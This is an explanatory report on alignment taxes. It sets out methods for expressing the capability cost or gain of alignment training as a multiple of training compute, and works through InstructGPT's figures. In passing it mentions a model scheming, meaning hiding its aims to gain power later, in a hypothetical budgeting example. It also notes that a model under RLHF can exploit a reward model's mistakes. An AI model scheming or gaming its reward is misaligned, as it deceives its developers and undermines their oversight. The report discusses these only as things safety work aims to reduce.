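# What published alignment results cost or gain in training compute

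## Alignment taxes and training compute: the background

Training a language model to behave more safely or follow instructions better usually changes its other abilities too, and the published figures for that change are hard to compare. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English Wikipedia so that they could later delete much of its knowledge of biology. The method slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by about 5%. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) looked at InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They estimated that this extra training improved performance on some benchmarks more than a 130-fold increase in training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) would have.

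One result is a small loss and the other a very large gain, in different abilities and different models. Training compute may serve as a common unit, since both papers estimate how much of it their results were worth. Most papers on alignment training report only benchmark points, the share of human raters who preferred one model's answers, or Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) illustrates the problem with such units. A rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points, because the first removes nearly every remaining error.

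### What an alignment tax is

In the broadest sense, an alignment tax is any extra cost of making an AI system aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that built InstructGPT, divided these costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a drop in some ability compared with an unaligned baseline.
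- A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time, payment for human feedback and computing.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

Leike guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was between 5% and 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The work took about nine months the first time, but about three for later models because the team could reuse data and code.

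This report covers the performance tax and one part of the development tax, direct compute, which is the compute the alignment step itself uses as a share of what pretraining used. Davidson and colleagues found that direct compute was typically under 1% for the techniques they surveyed, and about 0.3% for InstructGPT. Those figures are for models from 2023 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to recent reasoning models, which go through much longer reinforcement learning. Direct compute and the performance tax need separate columns because an alignment step that uses very little compute can still greatly harm or improve a model. Leike measured the performance tax in inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to produce answers. A model that needs 20% more inference compute to regain its old performance has a 20% tax.

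A performance tax can also be negative. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, used "alignment tax" for the lower scores they saw on some public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) turns this into a formula:

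alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a model's score falls from 60 to 57, the tax is 3, and if it rises from 60 to 62, the tax is −2. *SAVeR²* (2026), which studies models trained to reason at length before answering, instead defines a "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance and sets it to zero if performance stays the same or improves.

A measure of alignment tax that cannot go below zero hides any gains from alignment. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that earlier work on one family of models found a tax below about 10 billion parameters and an "alignment bonus" at 13 and 52 billion. Such a measure would record that bonus as zero tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

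Canale's definition also requires a fixed safety target. The tax is the capability a model loses when a developer brings it to that target, and the loss can be stated as the equivalent amount of training compute. The target matters because a method that barely changes a model's behaviour will probably appear to have a low tax. Converting taxes from different papers into one unit makes the capability losses comparable, but the papers define their safety levels differently, so the losses still don't correspond to the same amount of safety.

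### Training compute, loss and scaling curves

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to answer requests. The second stage, post-training, covers all later training. Most alignment training happens there, though some methods, including the one Shilov and colleagues tested, intervene during pretraining.

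The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several of a language model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and usually estimate it with a simple approximation:

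training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model uses roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four more operations to work out how to correct it. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter for regulators partly because it is easy to calculate and rises in proportion to the cost of the hardware time.

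Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress the information in text. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn to write code or act as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss therefore suits alignment methods that change pretraining, but researchers need some test of the finished model to evaluate RLHF.

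That test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what users care about, but Heim and Koessler note that they can rise suddenly as compute grows, while loss tends to fall smoothly.

Even with loss, equal improvements take different amounts of compute. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering loss from 10 to 9, where a model is still close to guessing at random, takes far less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. To account for this, they trained a size series, a set of models built the same way at several sizes. Theirs had four models, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, each trained on an amount of text proportional to its size. Plotting loss against compute for such a series and fitting a line through the points gives a scaling curve. Researchers can use the curve to look up how much compute the ordinary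 training recipe would need to reach any loss within the curve's range.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the compute that a reference recipe would need to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown used the idea to combine two trends from 2012 to 2018. The compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while better methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. That number estimates how much more compute researchers would have needed to reach the abilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative. They also warned that such comparisons sometimes produce an astronomical number without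 much meaning, and recommended looking at the whole scaling curve in those cases.

Davidson and colleagues applied the same reasoning to post-training. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute a model would need to perform as well without the technique as it does with it, divided by the training compute it actually used. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5.

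Heim and Koessler note that AI companies can use effective compute in their safety policies to set the checkpoints at which they test a model again during development. They advise regulators against using it, at least for now, because researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to tie it to or when in a model's life to measure it, and outsiders may lack the proprietary information needed to check a company's figure.

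Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. Compute does have equal units, and doubling it means the same thing at any scale. But a compute multiple still depends on the particular test used and its quirks. InstructGPT's gain of more than 130-fold holds for a few benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues found no gain on many others.

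### Why price a safety measure in compute

Suppose a developer is considering a training change that might make its model less likely to scheme, which means hiding its aims in order to gain power later. In trials, the change lowers the model's score on a reasoning benchmark by two points. The developer would find it hard to decide what to do with this result, because developers don't usually budget in benchmark points.

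Developers budget in compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with AI's share of the research and the oversight of AI agents. If the developer learns that the two points are worth 5% of a training run, it can ask what else it could do with that compute, and whether a lower risk of scheming is worth more than those other uses. It needs separate evidence that the change reduces scheming.

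A compute penalty also means a delay, which will worry a developer with a close rival. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a steady 3-fold a year, this progress makes up for a 5% penalty in about 17 days, and at 60-fold in less than 5. A change that doubled the compute needed would set the developer back by about seven and a half months at the slow rate and two months at the fast one. The range is wide, and a developer that is also adding hardware would catch up sooner, but the estimates are precise enough to distinguish a delay of days from one of months.

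*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build general AI using game theory and treats the alignment tax as extra computation and time. It argues that developers who fear a rival will get there first will accept as little of this tax as they can. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. For AI systems that do alignment research, which do not have to compete for customers, he thought a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable, depending on how much work there was to do.

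### Cost multiples and gain multiples

Some papers that report compute express it as a percentage lost, and others as a factor gained. Both can be expressed relative to the same baseline, the model trained without the alignment step.

- A gain multiple of 5 means that the baseline would have needed five times its training compute to match the aligned model.
- A cost multiple of 5 means that the baseline could have matched the aligned model with a fifth of its training compute.

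The number is always 1 or more, and the word "cost" or "gain" gives the direction. A negative alignment tax becomes a gain multiple.

The 5% in *Beyond Data Filtering* is a compute penalty, the percentage by which the baseline's compute could shrink before its performance fell to that of the altered model. A 5% penalty means the altered model uses 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times the compute the baseline would need for the same performance. For small penalties, the percentage of extra compute is close to the penalty itself, but for large ones it is much higher.

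| Compute penalty | Cost multiple |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

A multiple should also be reported with the model size and test used to measure it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a constant, because some training improvements are worth more at larger scales. The compute penalty of an alignment method could also change with scale. Shilov and colleagues measured their 5% figure on a 254-million-parameter model, orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems, and they describe their results as a proof of concept.

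## How to turn a reported difference into a compute multiple

A paper on alignment training usually gives a score for the aligned model and a score for some model without the alignment step. Turning the difference into a compute multiple takes five steps:

1. Choose the baseline.
2. Choose the measure of performance, such as loss on ordinary text or the score on a benchmark.
3. Find the baseline recipe's scaling curve for that measure.
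4. Look up how much compute the baseline recipe would need to perform as well as the aligned model, and compare this with the compute the developer actually used.
5. Add the direct compute of the alignment step.

Davidson and colleagues calculated their compute-equivalent gains in much the same way. They say the models should ideally be compute-optimal, meaning that their developers split the compute between parameters and training text to get the best performance, but published models often aren't. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own, so they have little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern.

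The scaling curve is usually the hardest thing to find, because many alignment papers test only one or two model sizes. Which method a researcher can use depends on the data the paper reports.

| Method | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss matching | The loss of both models, and a size series for the baseline | An estimate |
| Bracketing | An aligned model and a baseline of a different size | An upper or lower bound |
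| Log-linear interpolation | Benchmark scores for the baseline at two or more sizes | A rough estimate |
| Capability scale | Scores for both models on several benchmarks | A very rough estimate |

### The baseline and the measure

Base models, the obvious baseline for post-training, often do badly on a test because they continue the text of a question instead of answering it. A few solved examples in the prompt can correct much of this. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter model without them. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the examples alone had a gain multiple above 26.

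The choice of baseline can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose an aligned model scores 60 on a test where its base model scores 55 without examples in its prompt and 63 with them. Alignment then looks like a gain of five points or a loss of three. The baseline with examples is better for checking whether alignment training removed an ability, since it shows more of what the base model could already do. Where a paper had several baselines, Davidson and colleagues used the best one, which lowers the estimated gain. Their estimate of InstructGPT's gain in following instructions also leaves out what prompting alone achieved.

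The measure should not be what the alignment step trained the model to do. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, so a rise in human preference partly shows that the training worked, and may be weak evidence of other abilities. Davidson and colleagues also rejected benchmarks of fairness, alignment and safety, and tests graded by another language model.

Even a good benchmark covers only some abilities. More pretraining compute tends to improve a model at most things, while a post-training technique may help with only a few. A gain multiple of 5 on a mathematics test therefore doesn't mean that the technique is as useful overall as five times the compute. For some tasks, no multiple exists. Giving a language model a browser, for example, has no equivalent in compute, because no amount of training lets a model browse the web without tools.

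Models that reason at length raise another problem, because they tend to score higher when they can write more before answering. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, discussed this in a 2026 note on metrics of agent ability. Most evaluations fix the money, tokens or time a model can use and compare scores, but researchers can instead fix the score and compare the resources needed to reach it. A compute multiple also fixes the score, but compares the compute used in training, while METR's note is about the resources used when the model runs. To measure the effect of alignment training alone, researchers should give both models the same token budget on the test, or budgets so large that neither score is still rising.

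The question format also affects how well training compute predicts loss. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 small models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP each and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. In the usual format, where the model chooses a letter, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. It explained 61% when they measured the probability of the letter together with the full text of the answer. The best accuracy hardly changed, at 82.0% and 81.3%, but the second format gives a much more usable scaling curve.

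### Matching loss

Shilov and colleagues used loss matching for their 5% penalty. The method starts from the observation that loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

loss = α × C^(−β)

Here C is training compute, α sets the overall level of the loss, and β sets how quickly it falls. If β is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and twice as much lowers it by about 3.4%.

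An aligned model with a higher loss than the baseline matches a baseline trained with less compute. Solving the equation for the ratio of the two amounts gives:

cost multiple = (aligned loss / baseline loss)^(1/β)

When β is 0.05, the exponent 1/β is 20. If the aligned model's loss is 0.25% higher, the cost multiple is 1.0025²⁰, or about 1.05. A loss 1% higher gives 1.22, and a loss 5% higher gives 2.7. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to a lot of compute. If the aligned model has the lower loss, swapping the two losses in the formula gives a gain multiple.

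This power law implies that enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Real text is partly unpredictable, so many scaling laws add an irreducible loss, a floor that no model can get below. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) gives a common version with three terms: the floor, a term that shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and a term that shrinks as it gets more training text. For a size series in which parameters and text grow together, this simplifies to roughly:

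loss = floor + α × C^(−β)

Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute, so the formula for the multiple becomes:

cost multiple = ((aligned loss − floor) / (baseline loss − floor))^(1/β)

Suppose the baseline's loss is 2.000, the aligned model's is 2.005 and the floor is 1.6. The total loss is still 0.25% higher, but the part above the floor has risen by 1.25%, from 0.400 to 0.405. Using the old β of 0.05 would give a compute multiple of 1.28 instead of 1.05.

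β and the floor have to come from the same fit. A curve with a floor at 1.6 needs a β of 0.25 to be as steep at this point as the curve without a floor. The cost multiple is then 1.0125⁴, or about 1.05, the same as without a floor. The floor hardly affects the multiple for small changes but greatly affects it for large ones, especially gains.

| Aligned model's loss (baseline 2.0) | No floor, β = 0.05 | Floor of 1.6, β = 0.25 |
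|---|---|---|
| 2.005 | cost 1.05 | cost 1.05 |
| 2.2 | cost 6.7 | cost 5.1 |
| 1.8 | gain 8.2 | gain 16 |
| 1.6 | gain 87 | no finite multiple |

Extrapolation is risky for the same reason. Two curves may fit a set of small models equally well but give very different predictions for a large one. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which fits a more flexible formula to about 1,000 language models, reports that findings from smaller experiments frequently fail to carry over to full-scale training runs, which often use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A multiple from loss matching is best treated as applying only to the range of model sizes tested.

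Loss matching can also work for a benchmark if researchers measure the loss on its answers. Held and colleagues fitted one curve from compute to loss on MMLU and an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The second curve also predicted the accuracy of several models from other developers. Using the two curves in reverse would convert an accuracy into an amount of compute. But RLHF might change the relation between loss and accuracy, so researchers should check the second curve before applying this method to an RLHF model.

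### Bracketing between model sizes

If a small aligned model outperforms a larger baseline, the baseline recipe would need more than the larger model's compute to match it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is therefore a lower bound on the gain multiple. Davidson and colleagues used this method most often because it requires only two models and no fitted curve.

One example is AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. A version with about 300 million parameters and six extra techniques for training the model and selecting its answers solved 7.5% of the problems. A version with about a billion parameters and none of those techniques solved 6.7%. The larger model took about six times as much compute to train, so the techniques together had a gain multiple above 6.

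Bracketing can also give an upper bound. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. On two of the easier benchmarks, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had about nine times the training compute, so the gain multiple was below 9. On two harder benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain multiple was above 67.

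The same reasoning works for costs. If an aligned model scores below a baseline trained with half its compute, the cost multiple is above 2. If it scores above that baseline, the cost multiple is below 2. The model sizes in a published series are often several times apart, so bracketing can detect a very large gain but not a 5% penalty.

The ratio must be of training compute, which may differ from the ratio of parameters. The larger AlphaCode model had 3.9 times as many parameters as the smaller one and trained on more text, so it used about six times as much compute. Every GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the two ratios are the same for that series. When developers increase the training text in proportion to model size, the compute ratio is the square of the parameter ratio. The four models in Shilov and colleagues' series span a 7.5-fold range of parameters and therefore about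 a 56-fold range of compute.

Undertrained large models also inflate compute multiples, because they make scaling look less effective than it is. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM, for example, was trained on too little text for its size, so it performed worse than a well-designed model with the same compute would have. Davidson and colleagues first used PaLM to estimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering, and found a multiple of about 9 on two mathematics benchmarks. They then repeated the calculation with a series of Anthropic models that were probably less undertrained, and the multiple was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight benchmarks. Undertraining explains only part of the drop, because the second set of benchmarks differs from the first and has less mathematics.

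### Interpolating between two scores

Sometimes a paper reports how the baseline scores at two sizes, and the change from alignment is smaller than the gap between them. A researcher can then draw a straight line between the two scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The formula is:

multiple = r^(Δ/D)

In this formula, r is the ratio of the two models' training compute, D is the gap between their scores, and Δ is the change to convert.

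Davidson and colleagues applied this to process supervision, a way of training a verifier (a model that rates solutions to mathematics problems). The usual approach trains the verifier on whether the final answer is correct, while process supervision trains it on human judgements of each step. Process supervision raised the score by about 8 points. With the usual approach, a model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher (72% instead of 52%). Process supervision therefore had a gain multiple of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

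The compute multiple depends heavily on how much the benchmark score rises with compute. Suppose an alignment step lowers the score by one point. If ten times the compute raises the baseline's score by 8 points, recovering that point takes 10^(1/8), or about 1.33, times the compute. If ten times the compute raises it by only 2 points, recovering the point takes 10^(1/2), or about 3.2, times the compute.

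A flat curve also magnifies measurement error. If the true gap for a tenfold increase in compute were 1 point instead of 2, the compute multiple would be 10. If the gap were 3 points, the multiple would be about 2.2. Errors of that size are common. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

In the extreme case, more compute doesn't improve the score at all. When Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the larger of the two baseline models scored lower than the smaller one, so the formula gave a multiple of 0.05, which they called meaningless. For Minerva on the MATH benchmark, with both the extra training and a vote among many answers, their log-linear estimate was a multiple of 1,200,000. They considered some of the Minerva figures implausibly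 high and took them as a sign that a straight line described the real curve poorly.

Two models can't show whether a line is the right shape for the scaling curve, because a line fits any two points perfectly. In their general procedure, Davidson and colleagues used a scaling curve only if it had at least three model sizes and a good fit, though some of their rougher estimates relied on two sizes. It also helps if Δ is smaller than D, because the calculation then stays within the range of the data. For an agent called LATS, Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from a gap of 15 points to a change of 39 and got a compute gain of about 400 times, which they described as very uncertain. If the curve is almost flat, it may be better to report the change in points. METR similarly advises that the raw score is enough when more run-time spending barely changes it.

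Large multiples are more likely to be published because researchers have a reason to test a new technique on benchmarks where it does well, and to compare it with a larger model when that comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues warn that their highest figures may come from benchmarks where scaling happens to work badly. For alignment taxes, the incentive is probably to report small figures, since the developers of a safety method want to show that it does little harm.

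### Using a capability scale

Many current models have no published size series, and developers often keep their training compute secret. One alternative is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale and estimate how a model's score on it changes with compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) was an early step toward this, using about 100 public models. Their performance was consistent with a small number of underlying abilities, and model families differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities.

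Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced the abilities to one number per model. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a slope that determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens far above or below that point, so a score on a benchmark that is much too easy or too hard gives little information about the model's capability.

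Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores connect their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

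Training compute plays no part in building the scale. Ho and colleagues brought it in afterwards by looking at families of models with the same training recipe, and assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If k is the slope of that line, a change of Δ in capability converts as follows:

multiple = e^(Δ/k)

Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for three families of Meta's Llama models, and the average was 0.168. A drop of 0.1, which is the gap between GPT-4o and the slightly weaker Claude 3 Opus, would then correspond to a compute multiple of about 1.8. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, so the multiple could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3. For a drop of 0.5, the range is from 12 to more than 60. They also assumed that k is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

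A scale like this is much too coarse to measure small compute penalties. A 5% penalty would lower a model's capability score by about 0.009, and the published scores are rounded to the nearest 0.01.

The research group Epoch AI maintains a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Its *Methodology* explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The k of 0.168 doesn't apply to ECI points, so a researcher would have to estimate a new slope from a family of models on the ECI scale.

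The number of ECI points that a benchmark point is worth varies between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty in the index but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. For a model scoring about 50% on both, a drop of two percentage points would be worth one ECI point on WeirdML and about 0.4 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that relates ECI to the expected score, and reading it in reverse converts a score into an ECI value.

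The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do so fully. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. An alignment step might likewise harm one ability and improve another, and the two effects would partly cancel out in a single number. The benchmarks in the paper also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the scale could miss a decline in something like translation. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* describes an extension that gives each model four ability scores instead of one, which might separate such effects.

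Gaps in the data limit the method further. In its own evaluations, Epoch AI tests only the chat or instruction-following version of each model, so those scores can't be used to compare a base model with its aligned version. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also notes that compute figures are scarce for closed models and that coverage of small models is patchy. The method would work best for a developer that tested two finished models, one with a safety step and one without, on the same benchmarks and also had models of several sizes from the same family.

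### When the gap changes with scale

To track how a gap in performance changes with scale, Held and colleagues developed relative scaling laws. If two losses each follow a power law, so does their ratio:

treated loss / baseline loss = γ × C^(Δβ)

The constant γ sets the initial size of the gap, and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the treated model's β. When Δβ is negative, the treated model improves faster and the gap narrows as compute grows. When it is positive, the gap widens, and when it is zero, the ratio stays the same. Held and colleagues recommend interpreting the direction of the change only if a statistical test shows it is unlikely to be due to chance.

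They mainly used the method to compare kinds of test material, though they note that it can also compare ways of building models. With one training dataset, models at 10¹⁸ FLOP did about 29% worse on humanities questions than on science and technology ones, but the gap narrowed to within 5% at 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap between American and Nigerian English widened over the same range. A comparison at one compute level would have missed both trends, and an alignment tax measured at only one level could mislead in the same way.

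When the gap changes, there are also two defensible compute multiples. The first measures how much less compute the baseline could use and still match the aligned model. The second measures how much more compute the aligned recipe would need to match the baseline. The two are equal if the ratio of the losses is constant. Otherwise they differ, because the first depends on the baseline's scaling curve and the second on the aligned recipe's.

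Suppose the aligned model's loss is 5% higher than the baseline's, and β is 0.05 for the baseline and 0.04 for the aligned recipe. The baseline could match the aligned model's loss with its compute divided by 1.05²⁰, a compute multiple of 2.7. The aligned recipe would need its compute multiplied by 1.05²⁵ to match the baseline's loss, a compute multiple of 3.4.

Compute penalties like the one Shilov and colleagues reported measure how much less compute the baseline would need to match the aligned model's score. This is usually the more practical choice because it requires training models of several sizes only for the baseline. A developer that has already decided to use the alignment method would be more interested in how much extra compute the aligned model needs to match the baseline. That figure may not be finite. If the method removes some knowledge from the training data, further training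 on the same data may never bring the model back to the baseline's score.

Davidson and colleagues point out the same ambiguity for gains, and measured a gain as the extra compute the unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. METR notes that, similarly, the ratio of two run-time costs is the same at every score only if one curve is the other with every cost multiplied by the same factor.

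### Percentages and direct compute

The compute multiple for a penalty is 1 divided by the share of compute that remains, so penalties of 38% and 67% correspond to multiples of about 1.6 and 3. Rounding matters a lot when the penalty is close to 100%. A 98% penalty is a multiple of 50 and a 99.5% penalty is a multiple of 200, so a paper that reports "about 99%" leaves the multiple very uncertain.

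The last step is to account for direct compute, which is the compute the alignment step itself used. If this was a fraction d of the pretraining compute, a cost multiple has to be multiplied by (1 + d) and a gain multiple divided by it. For InstructGPT, d was about 0.3%, so the adjustment makes almost no difference. Minerva's extra training used about 10% of PaLM's pretraining compute, which would reduce a gain multiple of 5 to about 4.5. An alignment step that used as much compute as pretraining would double any cost multiple and halve any gain multiple.

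## InstructGPT: a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred to a 175-billion one

InstructGPT is a convenient first case because Ouyang and colleagues published benchmark scores for both GPT-3 and the aligned models at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The GPT-3 scores show how performance changes with size, so a researcher can convert the gains and losses from alignment into equivalent amounts of training compute. The models are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI announced in January 2022, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, that they had become the default for its customers.

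### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI started from the finished GPT-3 base models and trained them in three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. **Reward modelling.** For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
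3. **Reinforcement learning.** The supervised model produced 256,000 answers to a set of about 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted it to earn higher rewards.

The reward model gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people will choose:

probability that raters prefer A to B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

As in the capability scale, σ is an S-shaped curve, so two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. During the third stage, a penalty also kept the model close to its supervised version, because a model that moves too far from that version can get high rewards by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

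Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions in the third stage. The first, PPO, learned only from the reward and the penalty. The second, PPO-ptx, also trained on some of GPT-3's pretraining text. The name InstructGPT refers to PPO-ptx.

### The raters and what they preferred

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It tested applicants on, among other things, whether they recognised sensitive content and whether their rankings agreed with the researchers'. Most of the contractors came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

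Most prompts in the second and third stages came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in OpenAI's web interface. About 46% of the reward-model prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, and 11% were requests for brainstorming. Around 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI ran the final test on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

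Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% (±3 points) of direct comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, a prefix with examples that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that earned the highest reward, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

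These customers had written their prompts for an instruction-following model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

### Deriving the gain multiple

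The 85% preference rate can't be converted into a compute multiple, because OpenAI had no larger GPT-3 that might have matched the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Bracketing does give a multiple for the smallest InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, because raters preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

Every GPT-3 size trained on the same amount of text, so the compute ratio is simply the ratio of parameters:

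175 / 1.3 ≈ 135

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, also lists training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The largest model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days and the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 27.5, a ratio of about 132. Davidson and colleagues round this to 130, so InstructGPT had a gain multiple above 130 in human preference.

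The comparison behind this bound is indirect. Ouyang and colleagues plotted how often raters preferred each model to a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. A model that does better against that baseline will usually, but not always, be preferred in a direct comparison too.

Neither GPT-3 model was compute-optimal. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model should train on between 4.3 and 12 trillion tokens, at least 14 times as many as GPT-3 had. For a one-billion-parameter model, the estimate was 20 to 27 billion tokens, so the small GPT-3 trained on roughly ten times too much text for its size. Undertraining the large model inflates the apparent gain, as with PaLM, but overtraining the small one reduces it. It's unclear which effect is stronger.

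### The estimate of 3,900

Davidson and colleagues also give a much higher figure for instruction following, a gain above 3,900. They reached it by multiplying two bounds that they read from the chart of preferences:

- Supervised fine-tuning improved on GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt by more than a 30-fold increase in compute would have. This is roughly the ratio between the 175- and 6-billion-parameter models.
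- RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase would have.

The second bound implies that the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model did at least as well as the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Expressing that in GPT-3's compute requires knowing how large a prompted GPT-3 would have to be to match the supervised model. It would need more than 5 trillion parameters if the factor of 30 still applied at that size. OpenAI never trained such a model, and the factor of 30 comes from a comparison that started at 6 billion parameters. The product of 3,900 therefore depends on the untested assumption that supervised fine-tuning is worth as much at 175 billion parameters as at 6 billion.

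Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain from several techniques is often much lower than the product of the separate gains. Their estimates support this suspicion. They estimate that the few-shot prompt alone improved GPT-3's ratings by more than a 130-fold increase in compute would have. Multiplying all three bounds gives a gain above 500,000, though the largest model on the chart they come from used only about 130 times the compute of the smallest. A footnote to the estimate multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520, which is apparently left over from an earlier draft.

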